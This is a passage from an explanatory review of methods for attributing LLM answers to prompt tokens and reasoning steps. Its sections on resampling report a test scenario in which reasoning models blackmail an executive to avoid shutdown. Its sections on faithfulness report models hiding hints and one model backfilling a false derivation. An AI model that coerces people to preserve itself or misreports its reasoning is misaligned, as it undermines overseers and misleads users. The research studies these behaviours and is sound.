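The choice of score also affected the rankings. Rankings based on a token's logit and on its log probability had a correlation of 0.57. For log probability and probability, it was 0.47. A token's probability and log probability always rise together, so their gradients rank the inputs in the same way at any single point. But the probability changes along the path from the baseline to the input, so the two scores give different weights to the same parts of the path.

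These figures come from answers of at most 16 tokens, one attribution method and mostly one model. They show that the choices matter, but not how much they would matter for a long reasoning trace, where the model's own text is far longer than the question.

The same experiments also showed that completeness can fail in practice. The small model is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many subnetworks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router may switch to different subnetworks. The output then jumps by an amount that the gradients do not capture.

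The sum of the scores typically differed from the actual change in the output by 121% of that change with 50 points along the path, and by 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep its original choices, the difference fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200.

Even so, the rankings were useful. Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores and found that the output's score fell faster than with a random order for 91% of the targets. When tokens were restored one by one instead, the ranking beat a random order for 78%. Beating a random order is an easy test, but the size of the completeness gap was at best a weak guide to how well a ranking did. An incomplete set of scores may therefore be good enough for finding the most important words, but it can't support a claim that a sentence accounts for half of an answer's score.

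### Models that don't write from left to right

In a masked diffusion language model, a token may also depend on words to its right, because the model fills in its output in no fixed order. It starts with a mask token in every position and replaces these with words over several rounds.

Nguyen describes three questions one could ask after a model that generates text in rounds completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": which words of the prompt explain "Paris", what explains the half-finished text after a given round, and which round determined that the answer would be Paris instead of another capital. The third question requires assigning credit to rounds rather than tokens. The output's score doesn't divide neatly into one part per round, so a researcher has to disturb a round and measure the effect on the final text.

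*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients separately at each round. It holds fixed the words the model has filled in so far and compares the model's internal state with the prompt present to its state with the prompt masked. In theory, each round's scores add up exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt at that point. Comparing rounds can then show when a prompt word mattered and how much.

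Diffusion models also make it easier to choose a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that because these models are trained to predict words hidden behind mask tokens, the mask token actually means "no information at this position" to them.

Nguyen found that completeness was also less of a problem in a diffusion model. The gap generally shrank with more points along the path, from 26% with 128 points to 18% with 256 in one version of the model. This may be because the model sets the order in which it fills the blanks when it generates the text, and the attribution method can replay that order. But the two models Nguyen compared also differ in size, design and training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

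### Adding up influence along the chain

An attribution method that credits only the prompt may miss a sentence that influenced the answer through the first generated step. If the method can also credit earlier generated steps, they may receive most of the credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method called CAGE to address both problems. CAGE scores every link between an earlier and a later part of the text, then passes the credit of the generated parts back to the prompt.

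The links form a token influence graph. Its nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the output, and its arrows run from earlier parts to later ones. Walker and Ewetz call it an "attribution graph", but other researchers use that name for a graph of features inside the network. CAGE scores the arrows with an existing method, such as leave-one-out or Integrated Gradients. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores on the arrows into each generated part sum to one.

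Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p1 and p2, and the model writes two more, g1 and g2. The direct influences are:

| | from p1 | from p2 | from g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| on g2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Looking only at the direct influence of the prompt on g2, p2 seems twice as important as p1. But g2 depends mostly on g1, which in turn depends mostly on p1. Adding the indirect route reverses the order:

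- p1: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73
- p2: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

For longer texts, CAGE puts the direct influences into a matrix A and calculates the total influences at once as A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This equals A + A² + A³ + …, where A contains the direct links, A² the routes with two links, and A³ those with three. Links only run forward, so no route can be longer than the text, and the sum ends. The total influences of the prompt's parts on any generated part sum to one, as 0.73 and 0.27 do.

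Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with those scored as most important, and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. In every comparison, CAGE did better than the same method without a graph. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets of factual texts and multi-step questions, and 16% on short mathematics problems.

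The paper also reports an average gain of 40% on a different test. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the test assumes that all the original sentences matter about equally, so it favours methods that spread credit evenly. The deletion results are better evidence that CAGE describes what the models relied on.

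CAGE keeps its calculation simple by using no negative scores, so its graph can't show that a sentence made the output less likely. If p2 is a misleading hint and the model still answers correctly, CAGE gives p2 either positive credit or none. Multiplying along the arrows also assumes that influences combine linearly, which is false when two sentences affect the output only in combination. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the network's internal computation.

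The restrictions are meant to stop scores from growing out of control or cancelling each other out as they pass along the chain, which can happen when scores are negative or unscaled. In a test on 100 inputs, removing the restrictions made the deletion-based version clearly worse. For a version based on Integrated Gradients and attention, keeping the scores non-negative but not rescaling them gave very slightly better results on one model. The restrictions may therefore matter more for some scoring methods than for others.

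### Keeping the minus signs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative influence scores. Its example is a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. If a response names one of them, the mention of the other may have made that response less probable, which only a signed score can show.

DeltaTrace runs the model twice over the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in log probability among those tokens. At each operation, it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of a gradient. For example, suppose the network multiplies two numbers, and between runs the first rises from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 1 to 6. DeltaTrace credits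 the first number with its change times the average of the second, 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the second with its change times the average of the first, 1 × 2 = 2. Together these account for the whole rise of 5.

The scores therefore add up to the measured difference, and one can sum them over a sentence or a passage, but how they divide the difference is still partly a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to older methods of this type because they can give different attributions to two networks that calculate identical outputs in different ways. The objection appears to apply to DeltaTrace, since multiplying three numbers in a different order can change the credit assigned to each.

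Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. On one of their two deletion measures, DeltaTrace did best on ten tasks. Its advantage was large on a set of mathematics problems, where it scored 0.23 and the next-best method scored 0.35 (lower is better). It did worse than another method, FlashTrace, on the three tasks where the model had to look up several items at once. The comparison did not include CAGE.

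Unlike CAGE, DeltaTrace doesn't pass credit along the written steps, because both runs contain the same response. When the target is the whole response, DeltaTrace credits a prompt sentence for every step it made more probable. The prompt gets no credit for leading the model to write the earlier steps if the target is only the final answer, since those steps are the same in both runs.

### Deleting the model's own steps

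Explaining how the steps of a trace depend on one another requires scoring the earlier steps too. AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, aims to do this by deleting one unit of the prompt or the trace at a time and measuring how much less probable the later units become.

In the pens trace, with invented numbers and each step treated as a single token, "4 x 2 = 8" has a probability of 0.9 and "8 pounds" has 0.95 when the whole text is in place. If deleting "12 / 3 = 4" lowers these to 0.2 and 0.92, the deleted step has a score of 1.50 for the second line but only 0.03 for the answer, because the model can still copy the answer from "4 x 2 = 8". AttriCoT's scores measure direct dependence and do not add up effects that pass through other steps.

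One pass over the shortened text scores all the later units. A three-sentence prompt and a 144-sentence trace would therefore need only 147 passes to cover more than 10,000 pairs of an earlier and a later unit. For longer units, AttriCoT averages the log probability over the tokens so that long sentences don't get larger scores just because of their length.

Wei and colleagues then fit a linear model that predicts each unit's log probability from which earlier units are present. When every deletion removes only one unit, the fit adds nothing, because each weight equals the fall in log probability when that unit is deleted, unless an optional penalty shrinks the weight. The linear model becomes useful when some deletions remove two units at once. Wei and colleagues tried this with twice as many passes, but it improved the results on school mathematics problems by less than 1%.

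They tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each unit in a trace, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the most important, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. The closest competitor was a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which measures changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On the school mathematics problems, AttriCoT beat the stronger version of this method by 3% to 19%, depending on the model. On the other four datasets, it lost only on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, by a tiny margin.

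Part of this advantage comes from the test. AttriCoT scores a unit by deleting it and measuring the log probability of a later unit, and the test does almost the same thing with several units. A method that measures changes in the whole distribution is measuring something slightly different, so it can be expected to do somewhat worse.

Asking a language model to rank the units was much less accurate than measuring their influence with AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues tried this with the model that had written the trace and with the far larger GPT-OSS-120B. Even with a worked example in its instructions, GPT-OSS-120B reached only 43 to 66% of AttriCoT's score on the school mathematics problems.

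The scores also show that the first steps of a trace depended heavily on the question, and that this dependence then gradually declined. It rose again somewhere between the middle of the trace and about four fifths of the way through, with the rise coming later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have just reached, but they have not yet tested this.

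Deleting reasoning steps one at a time has the same weakness as deleting prompt sentences one at a time. Reasoning traces often repeat an intermediate result. If "12 / 3 = 4" appeared twice, deleting either copy might change very little, so both would get low scores even though the next line needs one of them. The method also measures only how well the existing text fits together without the step. Like any score based on a fixed text, it can't show what the model would have written instead.

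## Which steps would have changed the answer if they had gone differently?

Learning what a model would have written if a step had gone differently requires running it again, usually by resampling from some point in the trace.

In the two-token tree from earlier, if the first token is A, the model answers 10 in 40% of runs and 12 in 60%. If it is B, the model answers 15 in 90% of runs and 12 in 10%. The first token is a fork because changing it greatly changes which answers are likely. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched real outputs for such "forking tokens" in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each position, they sampled continuations after the more likely alternative tokens and looked for places where the distribution of answers changed abruptly. They found many, including some at punctuation marks.

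Testing several alternatives at every token requires generating an enormous amount of text, and a fork at a comma is hard to interpret. Most later work therefore resamples from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

### Forced answers and resampled sentences

Bogdan and colleagues compared several measures of a sentence's importance. They chose ten mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each. All the measures compare two distributions of final answers, P without the sentence and Q with it, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

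D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The simplest measure, forced-answer importance, tests how each sentence changes the answer a model gives without further reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, made it answer immediately 100 times, and compared the answers before and after each sentence. Calculations scored highest. But if a model can't answer correctly until it has done a certain calculation, and always does that calculation near the end, its forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point. The measure then gives no importance to the earlier sentence that led the model to the right approach.

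For example, in one of their traces, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first leaned towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

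Resampling importance avoids the problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. It compares the final answers of 100 rollouts that start just after the sentence with those of 100 that start just before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model begins the pens problem with "12 / 3 = 4" in 60% of runs and then answers 8 in 95% of them. After any other first step, it answers 8 in only 45% of runs and 24 in the rest. From the question alone, the model therefore answers 8 in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75% of runs. Comparing 75% with 95% gives the step a resampling importance of 0.23 nats.

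This understates how much depends on the step, because 60% of the rollouts meant to omit it contain it anyway. Counterfactual importance keeps only the rollouts in which the new sentence has a different meaning from the original. The comparison is then between 45% and 95%, and the score is 0.98 nats. Bogdan and colleagues used a small model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for their data.

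With this measure, calculations dropped well down the ranking, although they made up about a third of all sentences. Plans and expressions of doubt ("Wait…") scored highest, and the same pattern appeared in a second model with 8 billion parameters. This may be because a plan often determines the next calculation. If the plan is to divide twelve by three, the model will write "12 / 3 = 4" in almost every rollout.

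That also makes the measure unreliable for predictable sentences. If five of the 100 rollouts begin differently, the estimate of what happens without the sentence is based on only five answers. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become noisy with fewer than about ten such rollouts. They also used problems on which the model's answers varied, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold for easy problems.

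Resampling can also show how sentences affect one another. For each later sentence, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much more often a similar sentence appeared when the earlier sentence was present. In one trace, the model reached the wrong answer when counting how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. After it wrote that the difference seemed quite large, several later checks became 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. A late check of the 4s in the hundreds place corrected nothing, but it raised the probability of the sentence with the wrong final answer by 41 points.

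### Ideas that return after deletion

An idea can return after the sentence that expressed it is replaced. If "12 / 3 = 4" is replaced with a different sentence, the model may write "that makes four groups of three" two lines later and carry on as before. For counterfactual importance, a rollout is classified by its replacement sentence alone, so this one would count as a rollout without the idea.

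Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times its idea reappears after resampling. They resample from the sentence and search the whole continuation for a close match in meaning. If they find one, they resample again from that point, and repeat this until no match appears or they reach a fixed limit. They then calculate a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only the rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

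Macar and colleagues tried this on a test scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI system that manages its email. The system has found out that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Many traces contained statements that read like a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival".

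These statements had almost no effect on the decision. The models stopped restating them after about one to four rounds of deletion, sooner than any other type of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. A divergence of 0.003 means that no outcome's probability changed by more than about four percentage points. Plans, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, scored higher. The older counterfactual measure had given all sentence types fairly similar scores, so this difference appeared only when deleted ideas were kept from returning.

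The models may still have had a drive to preserve themselves, because the experiment removes a sentence and a model could act on a goal without writing it down. Macar and colleagues make a similar point, and call their result suggestive rather than definitive. But the result does count against quoting such a sentence as the explanation of the blackmail.

### Editing a trace by hand

A seemingly easier alternative is to write the replacement sentence oneself. To test this, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different trace. For comparison, they resampled at the same position until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

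Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, but after only 11.4% of the resampled ones.

The wording may explain part of this. A handwritten "But I'm not sure" fits anywhere and doesn't commit the model to anything, whereas one of the resampled sentences, "However, that's speculative", responded directly to a plan the model had just proposed. Either way, a researcher who inserts a stock phrase and sees no change can't conclude that doubt at that point would not have mattered.

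The contrast did not hold in mathematics, where the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled insertions and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so a handwritten one can work.

### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also detect an influence that the trace never mentions. Researchers often test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with such hints, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

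They then took the first sentence of the trace, placed it after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Since the new prompt doesn't contain the hint, any remaining influence from the hint has to come through the copied sentences.

The share of hinted answers rose as they transplanted more sentences, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. Any trace that ends in that answer should produce some rise, with or without a hint. The gradual shape is more informative, because the curve would have stayed low until the last few sentences if the model had reasoned normally and then switched to the professor's answer at the end.

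Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Explaining a trace like this by one decisive sentence would be wrong, even if each sentence looks reasonable on its own.

### Importance as advantage

KL divergence measures how far the answers moved, but not in which direction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity from reinforcement learning that shows the direction. Let s be the prompt and the trace so far, and let a be the next step.

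- **V(s)** is the probability that a rollout from s ends in the same final answer as the original trace.
- **Q(s, a)** is that probability once the step a is in place.
- **A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)** is the step's advantage.

In the pens example, the step "12 / 3 = 4" has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20 for the answer 8. One can also define the probabilities by whether a rollout ends in the correct answer, which is better for finding the step that led to a wrong answer.

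The paper's main example is a trace from a competition geometry problem with two similar steps. In the first, the model writes that there may be an error in the problem set-up and that it will recheck the set-up. In the second, it writes that there may be an error in the coordinates of point A. The first check did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

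If we treat this as a case with two answers, the second check has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Its KL divergence is 0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.94) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.06), or about 0.69 nats. If the check had instead lowered the answer's probability from 48% to 6%, the divergence would still have been about 0.69 nats, but the advantage would have been −0.42.

KL divergence also responds to changes among answers other than the one being explained. Suppose 8 stays at 50% while 24 falls from 40% to 10% and 6 rises from 10% to 40%. The divergence is 0.42 nats, but the step's advantage for the answer 8 is zero. Advantage is better for explaining why the model answered 8, while the divergence would also detect the change in which mistake the model was likely to make.

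Advantage has the same weakness as resampling importance, since the rollouts from s may contain the step. Du and colleagues show that, if one could recognise every repetition of the step, the correction would be simple:

A_LOO(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes this step next, and A_LOO compares the step with all the alternatives. For the pens, 0.20 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.50, which is the difference between 95% and 45%. The experiments did not use this version because it is difficult to decide whether two differently worded steps are the same.

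They also defend the uncorrected measure. A model that evaluates a logical formula correctly in every rollout has an advantage of zero at every step, even though it could not reach the answer without those steps. Zero then means the step was never in doubt, which is useful to know but easy to misread as "this step did nothing".

### Finding real jumps among noisy estimates

Du and colleagues generated 50 rollouts at each step. If the true probability is near 50%, an estimate from 50 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. Comparing consecutive steps can therefore reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a jump of 0.1 as reliably would take about 392 rollouts per step.

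They got around this by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability of the answer stays level between jumps, and they search for the positions of the jumps, or changepoints. A level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a jump of 0.1. They call a step consequential if the probability that its jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95%, and if the data place the jump at that step alone.

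As a check, they searched for consequential steps in one half of the rollouts, and the other half confirmed 97 to 99% of them. When they compared each step only with its neighbour, the other half confirmed 10 to 36%. The method's main weakness is its handling of gradual changes. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. A deliberately sensitive test found signs of such climbs in at most 13% of any model's traces, and the share was highest for the model that wrote long reasoning.

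Only about 2% of the steps written by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were consequential with its "thinking" mode off, and about 0.5% with it on, when the model writes much longer reasoning before it answers. In correct traces with thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt were the most likely to be consequential. Doubt also ranked high in *Thought Anchors*, but calculations did not. The difference may come from the measure or from the size of the model, since a small model that often makes arithmetic errors has a real chance of changing its answer with each calculation.

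### Traces that were heading for the answer from the start

Du and colleagues also looked at how the probability of a correct answer changed over whole traces. It was clearly above 50% at every step in 24% of the small model's responses with thinking off, and in 61% with thinking on. Larger models without thinking also had more such traces, from 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came from traces that would otherwise never have risen clearly above 50%, and little came from traces that recovered partway through.

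The measurement does not establish their conclusion that thinking and scale help mainly by ensuring that the model has effectively solved more problems before its response begins. A high probability at the first step means that the model will usually reach the right answer after writing out the rest of its reasoning, but it might need every one of 300 steps to do so. Showing that it already had the answer would require forcing it to answer immediately, as in the first *Thought Anchors* measure. The comparison also leaves out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, and these probably came from harder problems.

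Even with thinking on, the model was committed to its wrong answer from the first step in only 12.4% of incorrect responses. In 59%, it drifted towards the wrong answer gradually, and in 24%, a single step accounted for at least half of the shift. Many wrong answers may therefore not come from a single mistake.

Another experiment seems at first to conflict with the hint transplants. Du and colleagues asked the small thinking model to judge people's behaviour in 100 real anecdotes, with and without a line giving an expert's opinion. Adding the line reduced the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%. In the example they show of a response with the line, the probability of the final answer stayed close to 100% throughout, whereas Macar and colleagues saw a hint take effect gradually.

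The set-ups explain much of the difference. Du and colleagues left the expert's opinion in the prompt during every rollout, so it could settle the answer from the start. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so they measured only the influence that had already passed into the text. A hint can decide the answer at the start and still affect the reasoning gradually.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

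Du and colleagues tested whether language models can identify the important steps from the text, which would make rollouts unnecessary. They gave the models the question, the correct answer and the full response, and had them estimate each step's advantage. They scored the models with a measure that equals 1 if a model ranks every consequential step above all the others, and about 0.02 if it ranks the steps at random.

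Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score, the noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another, one ninth and one sixth of the respective ceilings.

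Training models specifically for the task helped more on responses with a wrong answer than on those with a correct one. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling, on new wrong-answer responses to the kinds of problems they had trained on. On responses with a correct answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10. Some of the success with wrong answers may come from a shortcut. Models without thinking often gave their wrong answer abruptly at the end, so marking the final line as consequential was a good guess.

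The responses came from small models, and the judges never saw a rollout. A better judge might do better. But the two geometry checks suggest why reading a response isn't enough to tell which steps mattered. Both checks were sensible, and their importance depended on how likely the model already was to find the error, which a reader can't tell from the text.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from the study of causes. A trace is sufficient if inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right one. A step is necessary if replacing it with a faulty or different step would make a right answer wrong. The probability that a step is both is hard to calculate in general, because it depends on what would happen to the same answer with and without the step.

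Yu and colleagues simplify the problem by using only traces that certainly lead to the correct answer. The probability is then 1 minus the chance of still getting the right answer after replacing the step. If the model still answers 8 in 45% of runs without "12 / 3 = 4", the step scores 0.55. To estimate that chance, they replace the step, generate several continuations that avoid the original idea, and have a model check whether each continuation is valid. They delete the step if it scores below a threshold, then move on to the next one.

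On school mathematics problems, one version of the procedure cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0% on the school problems and from 16.7% to 23.3% on the AIME problems. However, the procedure requires the correct answer as an input, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model could have solved more problems by itself.

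The school problems probably contained a lot of repetition, but a short list of necessary steps is not always a good explanation. If either of two steps is enough to reach the answer, neither is necessary, and the procedure can delete whichever it tests first. Some versions also use a different model to write the continuations. The result then shows what the second model can do without the step, which may differ from what the original model would have done. The scores are based on the correct answer, so they apply to a trace that ended in a wrong answer only if one replaces "correct" with "the answer the model gave".

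### What resampling costs

Running 100 rollouts for each step of a 200-step trace requires 20,000 continuations. At 100 rollouts per sentence, analysing an average *Thought Anchors* trace takes about 30 million tokens if a typical rollout rewrites half the trace. AttriCoT deletes steps without generating anything, so it needs only one forward pass per unit. Macar and colleagues consider the computation required to be the main limitation of their approach, and recommend it for analysis after a model has run, not for monitoring the model as it runs.

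Researchers can use fewer rollouts from each sentence when they are studying a model's habits instead of one trace. Macar and colleagues did this to study how an 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each combination of CV and applicant name, but only one new rollout from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged each group's effect on the share of "yes" decisions.

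For all eight CVs, some version of "the question is whether he should be interviewed" was among the sentences that most favoured the applicant, raising the share by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues think it shifted the model towards the standard for an interview, which is lower than the standard for a job. For one CV, the remark that the applicant was bilingual lowered the share by 5.9 points.

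Grouping also has problems, because an average over many traces can hide what a sentence did in one of them. Macar and colleagues report that remarks about an applicant being overqualified counted strongly against him. Yet for four of the CVs, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that raised the share of "yes" decisions most, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The effect evidently depends on the CV or on the exact wording.

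*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) avoids rollouts by changing the network instead of the text. The model first answers directly from the text before a step. A copy of the model is then trained to be less likely to write that step, while keeping its predictions on other traces about the same. The step's credit is how much the copy's confidence in the earlier answer differs from the original's. If the average log probability of the answer's tokens is −0.2 in the original and −1.0 in the copy, the credit is 0.8.

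Suppressing a step should also suppress the computation behind it. If the model's answer depended on that computation, its confidence in that answer should change. Because the method never regenerates the rest of the trace, the model can't make up for the missing step. In a test on 50 correct traces, deleting the steps with the lowest credit preserved accuracy better than deleting steps that received little attention or had low entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty while writing). Suppressing high-credit steps also changed answers much more often than suppressing low-credit ones, and it did no more damage to the model's accuracy on unrelated problems.

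However, because the measure relies on forced answers, it tests confidence in the answer the model would give before the step, which may not be the answer it eventually reaches. It also ignores whether a step supported or undermined the answer, so both kinds of step can get the same score.

Calculating the credit also takes a lot of computation, because every step needs its own round of training. Li and colleagues therefore calculated it for only 1,000 traces per model and trained a separate model to predict which steps were in the top 40%. They used its predictions to train reasoning models to write less, a purpose for which occasional mistakes are tolerable. This shortened responses by up to 62% on average and improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

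Scores that take little compute matter more when someone wants to explain a particular trace. The predictor uses only the text, like the judges Du and colleagues used, although picking out the top 40% of steps is easier than finding the consequential 2%. One could use such a score to select ten candidate steps and run rollouts only at those. Using 400 rollouts before and 400 after each step would take 8,000 continuations, fewer than half of the 20,000 needed to cover the whole trace, and would be enough to detect a jump of 0.1 at any of the ten. But the score might miss the step that mattered.

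## Does the reasoning that a model writes out explain its answer?

Resampling a trace takes a lot of computation, but anyone can read one. If the written reasoning correctly described how the model reached its answer, the other methods would hardly be needed.

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer only if the model writes the reasoning first, as in a chain of thought. If the model replies only "8 pounds" and the user then asks why, the justification can't have contributed to that answer. It could still correctly describe how the model reached the answer, just as a person can correctly remember how they did a sum.

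### Adding a hint to the prompt

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. For the pens, the hint might be "My teacher thinks it's 24". If the model switches from 8 to 24 and writes only "each pen costs 2 pounds, so twelve cost 24", it has left out the hint that changed its answer.

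In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint by reordering the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that reviews this research, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option with that letter, and that accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

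Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but they still often leave them out. When Chen and colleagues put an explicit answer in the prompt in a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. In another test, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason. R1's rates in the two tests differ by 20 percentage points, so neither is a general measure of how faithful its reasoning is.

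Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any description in sentences must leave most of them out. They applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, and in some models more than half of those chains passed.

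A hint test does not distinguish an explanation that omits a cause of the answer from one that states a false cause. Suppose the model was unsure whether 2 pounds was the price of one pen or of three, and the teacher's opinion led it to choose one pen. The sentence "each pen costs 2 pounds, so twelve cost 24" then omits the hint but correctly describes the calculation. If the model instead started from 24 and looked for arithmetic that would produce it, the same sentence gives a false account of where the answer came from.

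Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave a false account of its reasoning. Researchers gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine equalled 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of the network's internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. By contrast, in the hint transplants described earlier, the hint's influence built up gradually through the written steps. Those steps contributed to the answer, although the model did not write that the hint had influenced them.

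An omission can still be serious. In a hint test, the omitted cause changed the answer, so a user would want to know about it.

### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

Other tests check whether the written steps affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from what remained, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave with the full chain.

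The results varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test.

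A model's written reasoning can affect its answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting the reasoning affected answers more on this task than on all but one of the others tested.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Paraphrasing it hardly changed accuracy, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words. From these results, the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered, at least for this model.

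Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model was less likely than a 13-billion-parameter model to change its answer after reasoning. In a separate experiment with addition problems, the written reasoning mattered less for larger models and easier sums, probably because a model that can answer directly has less need for it. Whether reasoning affects the answer therefore depends on both the model and the task.

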